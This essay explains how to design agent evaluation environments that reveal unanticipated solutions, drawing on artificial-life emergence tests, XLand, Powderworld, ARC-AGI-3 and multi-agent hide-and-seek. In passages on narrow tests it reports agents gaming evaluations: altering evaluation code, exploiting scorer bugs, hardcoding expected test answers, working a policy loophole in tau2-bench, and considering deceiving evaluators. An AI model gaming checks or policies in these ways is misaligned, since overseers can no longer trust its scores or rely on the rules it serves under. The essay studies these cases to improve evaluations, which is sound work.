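# Designing evaluation environments that elicit unanticipated agent behaviour

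## What unanticipated behaviour is and why evaluators want to see it

An evaluation environment is a world, usually simulated, in which researchers test an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It can be a physics simulation with blocks and walls, or a copy of an airline's booking system with a customer to serve. Agents regularly complete the task in ways the designers did not expect. Many designers treat these solutions as a nuisance and patch the environment to prevent them. Others design environments to elicit them, because they can reveal things about the agent that the designers would not have thought to test.

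Interest in unanticipated behaviour is older than today's AI systems. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and hardware, were reporting cases in the 1980s. Game designers saw them when players solved puzzles in ways no developer had planned. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, produced more. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, for example, agents used boxes and ramps as tools against each other. Most such stories spread by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them from 90 submissions. The agents that evaluators worry about in 2025 and 2026 are mostly language models with tools such as a browser or a command line.

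### The parts of an environment

An example environment is a room whose objects are a box, a ramp and a wall across the middle. The rules cover gravity, friction, which objects can move, and what happens when two solids touch. The agent's permitted actions are walking, turning, pushing and a low jump. The task is a single instruction to get to the far side of the wall. The scorer, the procedure that turns an attempt into a result, is a few lines of code that read the agent's position when time runs out and return a pass if it is beyond the wall. The environment parameters include the wall's height, the floor's friction and the time limit.

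A run is one attempt from start to finish, and its transcript is the full record, including any reasoning the agent writes down. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". It also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

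The designer of the room intends the agent to push the ramp to the wall, walk up it and drop down the other side. Nothing in the objects, rules, actions, task or scorer specifies this solution, and the scorer checks only a position. So the agent might push the box to the wall and use it as a step. It might find the ramp too short and prop it on the box. Or it might press itself into the corner between box and wall until the physics engine, which separates overlapping solids by forcing them apart, throws it out on the far side. All of these earn the same pass. Using the box as a step or a prop is a valid unanticipated solution because it achieves the purpose of the task and stays within the rules. Being thrown through the wall is an exploit because it works only through a flaw in the environment, where the designer meant walls to be solid.

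### Unanticipated by whom

Behaviour is unanticipated if the designer did not foresee it when setting the rules, the task and the scorer. It therefore depends on what a particular person expected as well as what the agent does. Climbing on the box is unanticipated if the designer left it there as clutter, but intended if the designer put it there as a step. Lehman and colleagues similarly define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those rest on intuition, past experience or theory, and they call it part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Surprise can be subjective without being vague, because designers can write down what they expected.

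People can fail to foresee what their own program will do. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from computer science: for many programs, nobody can predict the output without running them. In the room, the designer knows every friction coefficient but has not worked through the sequences of pushes. With ten actions to choose from at each of a hundred steps, there are 10^100 possible sequences.

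Random variation between runs differs from unanticipated behaviour because designers expect it. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of runs will pass three in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. Given enough runs, an agent that moves at random may even get over a wall. No designer will have foreseen that exact run, but it doesn't show anything the agent can do again. Repeating the run is the easiest way to tell luck from a method.

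Designers also anticipate plain failure. They expect a weak agent to walk into the wall until time runs out. Total failure is still worth checking, because according to the same guide, a pass rate of zero over many runs with the strongest current models is most often a sign of a broken task. Unanticipated behaviour also need not be complex. A forty-step assembly that the designer scripted in advance is fully anticipated. Walking round the end of a wall takes one idea and almost no steps, but it is unanticipated if the designer forgot to join the wall to the side of the room.

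### The 1999 test of emergence

The best-known attempt to pin this down came out of artificial life, where researchers were attaching the word "emergent" to almost anything striking. Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test in a 1999 journal article, "Design, Observation, Surprise!", and set it out again in a conference paper of the same year. Their model was Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which avoids defining intelligence and describes a situation in which an observer would grant the label. As Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, frame it, there is a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and three conditions must hold:

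- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully but describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link from one to the other is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

For the room, L1 describes masses, friction and contact forces, and L2 includes words like "step" and "bridge" that do not appear in the physics code.

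Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends in one direction for ever, which surprises even an observer who knows both rules. The roboticist Luc Steels had called the behaviour of a wall-following robot emergent because describing it takes a category, equal distance from the wall, that the robot neither senses nor uses. Ronald and colleagues disagreed. The robot fails the test because anyone told that it avoids obstacles and seeks walls can work out that it will follow them.

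Simulated flocking is the awkward case, because observers stopped being surprised by it even though the birds' rules stayed the same. Each bird steers by its neighbours, keeping clear of them, matching their heading and staying near them, and the flock parts around an obstacle and closes up behind it. In 1987 this clearly counted as emergence. By 1999, Ronald and colleagues wrote, one could maintain that it no longer counted, since film and graphics people used the technique everywhere and nobody was surprised any more.

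The test's weakness is that surprise fades as a behaviour is explained. Its inventors acknowledged this and said that the thing to judge was how quickly the surprise fades. The behaviours a team studies hardest and explains best therefore lose the label soonest, which is a perverse result for an evaluator. Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, because people who have heard the explanation overestimate how predictable the event was. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues ask their readers to give the original experimenters some leeway.

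Ronald and colleagues also briefly suggested a fix. Researchers could document their expectations before looking, which would change the test to "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". This version did not catch on, even with its inventors. *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* (Sipper, 2013) restated the test with its original clauses. For evaluation, however, the fix is arguably the most useful part of the proposal. If "unanticipated" means absent from a dated list of expected solutions, a behaviour still counts as unanticipated after someone has explained it and the surprise has faded.

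Behaviour can also be emergent without being unanticipated, or the reverse. Propping the ramp on the box relies on an emergent interaction, an effect that several rules produce together and none produces alone, but a careful designer might foresee it. A typing error that makes the scorer pass every run is unanticipated but not emergent.

### Expecting a surprise without knowing which

A designer can be sure that a new solution will appear without knowing what it will be. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of outcome. A mail cart that follows a painted line should give its engineer "unsurprise". An imagined litter-collecting robot, whose controller evolved in simulation, gives "unsurprising surprise". It picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish it finds, and its engineer cannot fully explain its odd trajectories in terms of sensors and motors, but the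 surprise stays within known bounds. "Surprising surprise" goes beyond those bounds and takes the observer aback altogether. An earlier paper by Ronald and Sipper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, compares the bounded kind to planning one's own surprise birthday party. It also imagines a case where the surprise is no longer bounded, in which a face scanner recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 per cent at city hall, where the lighting is different.

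An evaluator can prepare for unanticipated behaviour without guessing what form it will take. If a room contains a ramp, a loose box and a high wall, its designer can predict that some agent will do something with the box. The designer can then score the agent's final position instead of its use of the ramp, record every movement, and isolate the simulation from anything it could harm.

Video games have a related distinction between intentional and unintentional emergence. Emergence is intentional when designers supply consistent rules and mean players to improvise with them, and unintentional when players find uses the designers never meant to allow. Designers can intend improvisation without foreseeing the form it takes. The designers of *Deus Ex* (2000) wanted players to find their own way past obstacles, but were still surprised to see them climb walls by sticking explosive mines to them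 and stepping on the mines. Skiing in *Starsiege: Tribes* was unintentional. A fault in the physics let players "ski" down slopes at great speed by tapping the jump key, and this became central to the game, displacing the vehicles its designers had planned for crossing the large maps. A studio can keep a fault that players enjoy, but an evaluator has less freedom to do so, because a test score is supposed to be evidence about the agent, and a score achieved by exploiting a physics fault is also evidence about the physics engine.

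### Capability and propensity

Evaluators want to know both an agent's capability, which is what it can do under favourable conditions, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally draws the same contrast. Propping the ramp on the box shows a capability. If the agent can do that but squeezes itself through the wall in nine runs out of ten, those nine runs are evidence of a propensity.

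The two call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. Psychologists who design exams commonly model the chance of success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a how sharply the question separates strong from weak. More ability always helps. With a tendency such as caution, too much can hurt as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u and multiply two such curves:

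P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, and the factor A (with an adjustment to a for narrow bands) scales its peak to 1 in the middle of the band. Without the upper limit, it becomes the ordinary ability curve. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless agent and a timid one both choose badly, even if they can calculate the averages.

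Romero and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, tested on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the supplied text. This gain is not universal, and the researchers note that a given propensity is irrelevant to many tasks.

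The purpose-built questions in both projects are also limited to three multiple-choice options written in advance, so they can't reveal an inclination to do something else. That is a reasonable trade-off for clean measurement, but it means somebody must already have thought of a tendency for the questions to detect it. Evaluators need an open environment to see tendencies that nobody thought of.

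### What a narrow test misses

A test that accepts only intended solutions can lose both kinds of knowledge in a single run. In the benchmark τ2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Its airline policy barred changes to basic-economy flights, and the scorer required the agent to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let customers upgrade their cabin and that tickets in the higher cabin could be changed, so it upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. The benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic holds that the model found a better solution for the user, but the model's system card, the document published with its release, describes the episode under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". The airline might well regard it as a loophole too. When the developers added wording that ruled out any path to a changed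 flight, the behaviour stopped.

How to score the run is a separate problem, but recording only a failure hid the model's ability to chain permitted steps towards a goal and its inclination to look for a way round a restriction when the wording leaves one open. Someone deciding whether to put the model on a real service desk would want to know about both.

A passing score can hide just as much about how an agent behaved. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) define the problem formally in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. Let M be the score and φ some property of interest, such as the strategy an agent uses. If two agents A and B exist with M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then M does not identify φ. In one of their examples, two agents repair a program until all its tests pass, but one writes the expected answers for the failing cases into the code while the other fixes the underlying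 fault. The room's position check has the same defect, since it gives the same result whether the agent climbed or was ejected. Cherep and colleagues do not object to scores that do identify the property in question. They also repeat a warning from animal research that failing to detect a capacity does not establish its absence. An agent that never touches the box may be unable to use it, or may not have needed it because the ramp was good enough.

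In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that building better tests can be enough, because agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in ways designers did not foresee, and stronger agents will probably find more. The resulting scores can be too high or too low. An agent that copies a repair from a project's version history looks more capable than it is, while on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, an overly strict margin in the scorer led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Opus 4.5. Scores can also miss differences in behaviour. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. These documented cases show that a score alone can mislead, but they do not establish how common the problem is across evaluations.

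Leaving room for unforeseen behaviour makes results harder to judge. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run, and that the task description should make clear everything the scorer checks. An environment can meet that standard and stay open if the description states the goal and the limits clearly but doesn't prescribe a route. "Reach the far side without passing through anything solid" is as definite as "use the ramp", but it also allows the agent to use the box. The designer must then check whether the agent passed through anything solid, which the original scorer could not do because it read only one position at the end of the run.

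## How simple rules about objects combine into new solutions

A task description can leave the agent to decide how to reach the goal, but the environment's rules determine how many ways there are to reach it. For example, an agent that uses a box as a step combines a rule about what it can push with a rule about what solid objects can support.

### Rules for pairs and rules for properties

A designer can write interactions between objects in two ways. One is to write rules for specific objects, so that a torch burns a rope and a key opens a chest. The other is to give every object properties, such as heavy, flammable or climbable, and write rules about those properties, so that anything burning ignites anything flammable it touches.

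If every rule in an environment names specific objects, such as "a torch burns a rope", then the only pairs of objects that interact are those a designer considered. A rule about properties, such as "anything alight burns anything flammable", can also cover pairs the designer didn't consider. If three object types can be alight and four others are flammable, this one rule covers 12 pairs, though the designer may have had only one or two in mind.

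The gap widens as the environment grows. If the designer writes rules for named pairs, an eleventh object type creates 11 new pairs to consider (one with each existing type and one with itself). If the rules refer to properties, the designer only has to mark the new object as heavy, flammable and so on, and the existing rules determine how it interacts with other objects. A designer who adds a wooden crate as something to climb on, and marks it flammable, has therefore also added fuel for fires.

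Properties make longer chains possible too. Suppose a rope holds a heavy crate near the ceiling. An agent can burn the rope to bring the crate down, then climb on it to get over the wall. Fire, gravity and climbing each follow an obvious rule, and the designer may have made ropes flammable for a different puzzle. Rules that name specific objects can also form chains, if one rule produces an object that another uses, but property rules have the advantage that the designer may not have foreseen even the individual links.

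### Counting the combinations

The number of ways to choose k objects from n types, ignoring order and allowing repeats, is

C(n + k − 1, k).

The count includes repeats because two stacked boxes are a combination. Ten object types therefore give 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. An agent with 12 actions that takes five steps has 12^5 = 248,832 possible sequences. Trying every sequence with every triple would take 54,743,040 runs, even if the objects always started in the same places.

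A person who watched one run a minute without stopping would need 173 days for a single triple and about 104 years for all of them. The engine behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games for testing agents, had to run at 1,000 frames a second or more, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At 1,000 frames a second, a computer would finish all 54.7 million runs in about three days. But with ten steps instead of five, a single triple has nearly 62 billion sequences and would take almost 20 years. Even for short runs, a program can list the sequences that reach the far side of the wall, but someone still has to look at them to see how they work.

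Most combinations are useless. When two rocks touch, usually nothing happens, and many actions walk the agent into a wall or undo the previous step. On an open grid, for example, there are 1,024 ways to take five steps north, south, east or west, but they lead to only 36 different squares. The ARC Prize Foundation's developers use this redundancy to check their games. Their software builds a graph whose nodes are game states and whose links are actions, and it merges sequences that reach the same state. Even when the software can't complete the graph, it can bound how often random play would win.

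A random player wins the first level of one game, a tutorial, once in 355 attempts. The developers' limit for accepting a level was one win in 10,000. At that rate, 248,832 equally likely sequences would still include about 25 winners. Many might be variations on one idea, but the designer probably hasn't thought of all the others. An agent can't try everything either, so it needs practice, good guesses or an understanding of the rules to find the few useful combinations.

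### The chemistry engine in *Breath of the Wild*

Nintendo's developers described a well-known system of this type at the 2017 Game Developers Conference, in a talk about *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. The game has a physics engine, which calculates how things move, and what the developers called a chemistry engine, which determines their state. The chemistry engine separates elements, such as fire, water and electricity, from materials, such as trees, weapons and characters. Its three basic rules are that elements can change the state of materials, elements can change the state of other elements, and materials cannot change the state of other materials.

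Fire therefore ignites wood, water puts out fire, and two logs merely bump into each other. The rules apply wherever an element meets a material, so the developers did not need a separate rule for each tree and torch. The two engines also affect each other. Burning grass creates an updraught that lifts a player who opens a glider above it.

This was a design talk, not an experiment, so it is good evidence of how Nintendo built the game but not of how often players surprised its developers. *Amorphous Fortress* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2023) lists one unintentional behaviour from the game, in which players used slow motion and a bomb to fly across the map. That shows such combinations occur, but one famous trick from a game with millions of players is weak evidence of what an agent would find in a few hundred runs.

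### Powderworld

*Powderworld* (Frans and Isola, 2022) presents a simpler world for experiments with learning systems, a two-dimensional grid in which each cell holds an element such as sand, water, fire or wood. Some of its rules use properties that every element has, such as its density and whether gravity affects it. If gravity affects both an element and the one below it, and the lower one is less dense, the two swap places. Air has density 1, so this one rule makes sand (density 2) fall and gas (density 0) rise.

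Other rules apply to particular elements. Lava turns to stone where it meets water and creates fire where it meets air. Fire spreads to wood, plants and dust, and burning dust also creates a blast that pushes nearby elements away. Lava running down a slope can therefore start a fire that ignites dust, and the blast can scatter a pile of sand, although no rule makes lava move sand.

In the first set of experiments, neural networks had to predict the state of the grid eight time steps later. Frans and Isola trained them on random arrangements of lines, circles and squares, and tested them on eight hand-designed scenes, such as a fire burning a vine. Networks trained on more varied arrangements made better predictions. Networks that had seen more elements also adapted better to three new ones (gas, stone and acid) after brief extra training. Without the extra training, the number of elements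 seen earlier made little difference.

The second set of experiments used agents, which had three tasks:

- **Sand-Pushing.** The agent creates wind to blow sand into a slot.
- **Destroying.** The agent places a few elements, such as fire or acid, and tries to leave as much empty space as possible.
- **Path-Building.** The agent adds or removes pieces of wall to guide water into a container.

Frans and Isola varied the number of randomly shaped obstacles during training, from none to 64, and tested the agents on layouts they had not seen. Agents trained with more obstacles did better in Destroying and Path-Building. In Sand-Pushing, adding obstacles improved results up to eight and worsened them after that, perhaps because the rewards became too erratic to learn from.

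Path-Building comes closest to producing unanticipated solutions. Extra shapes generally made the training tasks harder and lowered the reward, but in Path-Building some shapes raised it by helping to carry the water to its goal. The software had placed these shapes at random, so nobody had planned them as channels. Some of the gain may have come from lucky layouts that would have carried the water without the agent's help. Frans and Isola measured how well learning transfers to new situations and did not count unforeseen solutions.

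### XLand's production rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes DeepMind's XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids that interact according to "production rules". Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being within a metre of a black cube, and a list of objects to create. When that condition is met, the sphere and the cube disappear and the objects on the list replace them. If the list is empty, nothing replaces them. Other conditions involve touching, holding or seeing an object.

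These rules specify which objects they apply to, so new solutions have to come from chaining rules together. To create a single-player task, the software first picks a goal, such as holding a particular object. It then adds between one and four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to produce what the goal requires. It also adds up to ten useless objects, along with "dead-end" rules that can use up something the agent needs. Finally, it hides some or all of the rules from the agent. The team estimates that 12 combinations of shape and colour, at most five rules and at most 20 objects allow at least 10^40 different tasks.

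The team trained an agent called AdA on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, then tested it on 1,000 new ones with several trials at each. The world reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory. With more trials, AdA's final score improved on over 80 per cent of the tasks. On another 30 tasks that the team wrote by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as human players did, although the humans complained of lag.

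In one of these, "Wrong pair disappears", the goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tried various pairs and either solved the task or made it impossible. With more trials, it collected the right pair faster, and by the eighth it scored nearly as well as a version with extra training on the hand-written tasks.

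This is good evidence that an agent can work out rules nobody has told it, but weaker evidence of unanticipated behaviour, because the team knew the solution to "Wrong pair disappears" and the software built each random task around a chain that works. Some of the 25 billion tasks very probably have other solutions that nobody has looked at. AdA's score is its total reward, which does not show whether it followed the planned chain.

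### What an agent needs to use a combination

An environment can have rich rules and still allow only the solution its designer planned. Other solutions are more likely when actions are general-purpose, changes last, rewards depend on outcomes instead of steps, and the agent has enough time.

General-purpose actions work on many objects. In the XLand task "Push, don't lift", hidden rules destroy anything the agent picks up. Most XLand tasks involve lifting, but the agent's body also pushes whatever it walks into, so it can move the cubes into place this way. A similar freedom to move objects made "box surfing" possible in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. By contrast, the agent in Powderworld's Sand-Pushing task can create only wind, so it can't dissolve an obstacle with acid, which agents in the Destroying task can use.

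The agent's changes to the world must also last long enough to build on. A box is no use as a step if it slides back to its starting place. In one two-player XLand task, the agents have to pass objects over a wall and combine them, but two of the three starting objects can't move. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that this "prescribes a very specific solution strategy". Lasting changes also let an agent permanently ruin its own chances, as the dead-end rules show.

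When the reward is for the outcome, the agent can choose how to reach it. The XLand task "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut" shows the agent a series of rules that leads to the goal, but also has a hidden rule that gets there faster. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal by either route, so it benefits from taking the shortcut. Giving points for following each visible rule would discourage this. The same problem occurred in practice in *XLand-MiniGrid*, a grid version of XLand. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) tested several training methods there with rules that changed in every episode, and one object could have any of up to 36 possible rules. OMNI, which relied on fixed sequences of target states, did considerably worse than the other methods because the right sequence kept changing.

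Designers reward intermediate steps because an agent rewarded only at the end gets no sign of which early actions were useful. In XLand's "Crafting pyramid", the agent must combine eight objects into one by triggering seven rules, with no reward along the way. The team thought this seemed easy for people but hard for agents.

The last requirement is an appropriate amount of time. In "Two doors", the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the agent can reach only one of them before the trial ends. With a single trial it has to guess, but with several trials and a memory it can check one and then the other. If the agent has too much time, it can succeed by trying everything, so *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) sets a default limit of three times the grid's height times its width, or 243 steps on a nine-by-nine grid. Other numerical settings can also make a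 solution possible or impossible.

Even an environment with all four may not produce the behaviour. In "Spacer tool", the agent must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Human players managed this, but AdA did not. The team links this failure to how rarely one object serves as a tool for moving another in XLand. Some language-model agents also find something useful and then ignore it.

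### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether current AI systems can discover rules for themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 with 135 environments, of which 25 are public. Each is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. The prompt states only that the agent is playing a game and that its goal is to win, without explaining what the actions do or what counts as winning.

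Every game has several mechanics and at least six levels. The first level introduces the basics, and later levels are harder mainly because the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games avoid language, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of the ten completed.

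The scorer compares the number of actions the agent uses, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the number used by the median person who finished the level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)².

An agent that takes 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the official test stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions. These rules make blind search a poor strategy. It worked better in a 2025 preview competition, where a game could last up to 96,000 steps, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The two best entries explored as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58 per cent.

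Scores have risen quickly. At release, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private set, which the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

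The harness matters when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. An agent that forgets what it has learned about the rules can't combine them, so a low score may reflect its memory more than its ability to discover rules.

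ARC-AGI-3 tests whether players can discover rules that its designers already know. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended. The developers also work to remove accidental solutions. Their software plays at random for up to a million steps to check for faults and make sure that nobody can beat the later levels by luck.

Neither the original paper nor the analysis of Astra counts solutions that the designers had not planned, but the paper does limit how much an exploit can raise the score. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI system finds an exploit that takes two, the ratio of 10 would earn 100 times the normal score after squaring. Capping the ratio at 1.15 reduces this to about 1.3 times. This protects the average, but it also means that a two-action exploit, a clever legitimate shortcut and a run only slightly faster than the baseline can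 all earn the same score.

Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It may have carried out the expected solutions more efficiently, or it may have found some that the designers missed. The analysis concentrates on how Astra worked. Astra invented a compact notation to track objects and plans, and when a different harness let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and other tools. These behaviours don't show whether its routes through the games were new.

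Much of the material needed to count unplanned solutions already exists. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* places each action next to the model's reasoning, although it uses these records to explain failures, such as mistaking a game for a more familiar one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released 342 step-by-step human replays of the public games, and *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. The developers wrote a description of each game before building it and saved recordings of winning play. Comparing successful runs with those descriptions and recordings would be a reasonable way to start.

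## How competition between agents produces new strategies

An agent working alone in a fixed environment has little reason to keep looking once it has found a method that works. If it can get over a wall by standing on a box, the same method will work next time. But if a second agent is rewarded for stopping it, that agent may drag the box away. The first agent then has a new task, getting over the wall without the box, even though the designer hasn't changed the objects, the rules or the scorer. If it succeeds by using a ramp, the defender has a new task too.

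*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) calls a series of tasks that arises in this way an autocurriculum, a term from Joel Leibo and colleagues. In an ordinary curriculum, a teacher chooses exercises and orders them by difficulty, whereas the exercises in an autocurriculum come from opponents and get harder as the opponents improve. Baker and colleagues compare this to an evolutionary arms race, in which a successful mutation in one species puts pressure on its neighbours to adapt.

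Programs had already become superhuman at backgammon and Go by playing against themselves, but board games are very different from the physical world. A group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to know whether competition would also lead agents to use objects as tools.

### The hide-and-seek game

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms. The area also contains two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. An agent can move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view.

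A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. The first 40 per cent is a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and no agent is rewarded. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area.

Nothing in these rewards refers to boxes or ramps, but the arithmetic shows how an opponent's success can make them valuable. Preparation takes 96 steps, which leaves 144. If the hiders are all out of sight for a fraction p of those steps, then, ignoring penalties,

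hiders' total = 144(2p − 1), seekers' total = −144(2p − 1).

If a shelter hides all the hiders throughout, they earn 144 points and the seekers lose 144. The seekers score two points more for each step with a hider in view than for a step spent outside, so a seeker that gets in with 50 steps left gains 100 points for its team. Climbing over shelter walls earned the seekers nothing until the hiders began building shelters.

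The researchers trained the agents through self-play, against copies of themselves. All the agents used the same neural network, but each acted on its own observations. After each batch of games, the training algorithm adjusted the network to make actions that had turned out better than expected more likely. Hiders and seekers improved together, so neither side spent long playing opponents that were much weaker or much stronger. Giving each agent its own network produced the same stages but took more games.

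### Six stages, two of them unexpected

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and locked them, so the seekers couldn't pull them apart. This probably didn't surprise the designers much, since they had included the preparation phase to let hiders run away or change their surroundings.

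The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to counter the fort by dragging a ramp to it and jumping in. The hiders countered this only 10 million episodes later by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their fort. They may have needed less time because they already knew how to move and lock boxes. In a simpler version of the game, where agents couldn't lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doors.

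By these intervals, ramp defence appeared after about 110 million episodes. Baker and colleagues report elsewhere that their default model reached it after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours, so the counts are approximate.

The researchers originally believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, because the hiders had locked the ramp, which seemed to be the seekers' only useful tool, out of reach of the fort. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. The simulation allowed this "box surfing" because an agent could propel itself and the box it was holding without touching the ground.

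The hiders responded by locking all the boxes and the ramps before building their shelter. The paper has no separate episode count for this sixth stage. In its summary of the project, OpenAI describes some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as long as the training before ramp defence. A team that stopped at 200 million episodes might well have concluded that the hiders had won. One side's long dominance is therefore weak evidence that the other has no new strategies left to find.

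A new defence does not always restore the defender's score. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. They also saw hiders run away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Competition rewards such exploits in the same way as legitimate tactics. Locking every box is legitimate, but the hiders would have had much less reason to learn it if the flaw had not let the seekers surf. Removing the flaw would therefore probably have removed both unexpected stages, the surfing and the locking.

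### The hiders that trapped the seekers

The researchers also tried games with food. In one, the hiders could eat food in the middle of the play area, but only while they were all out of sight. The researchers wanted to see whether this would change where the hiders built their forts, and the hiders learned to build around the food.

A second game, food protection, turned out differently. Three hiders and two seekers played with seven elongated boxes and 50 pellets of food spread over a large central square. The seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Being seen no longer mattered. The hiders had the first 100 of 200 time steps to prepare and could not move during the last 60, when the seekers could collect food.

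The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort covering as much food as possible, but this never happened. After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders had instead learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders used two boxes to make the trap secure.

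Baker and colleagues call this behaviour "completely surprising". In hindsight, the rules made it attractive. The seekers could not move themselves during the preparation phase, but other agents could still move them. Walling in two agents also takes far fewer boxes than walling in 50 scattered pellets. The researchers had thought of the boxes as a way to protect food, but the reward depended only on how much food the seekers collected.

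Trapping the seekers is a valid unanticipated solution because it relies on agents being solid and pushable, whereas box surfing depends on an error in the simulation. A designer who wanted to study construction could have ruled out trapping by fixing the seekers in place, but would then have learned less about what the hiders could do together.

The strategy also persisted after changes to a penalty that discouraged hiders from going near the walls. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with an elongated box.

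### Competition compared with rewards for exploring

Competition is not the only way to get agents to try new things. Researchers can also reward an agent directly for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach known as intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with a simple form of it, in which the program counts how often the agent has been in each state and pays

reward = 0.1 / √N,

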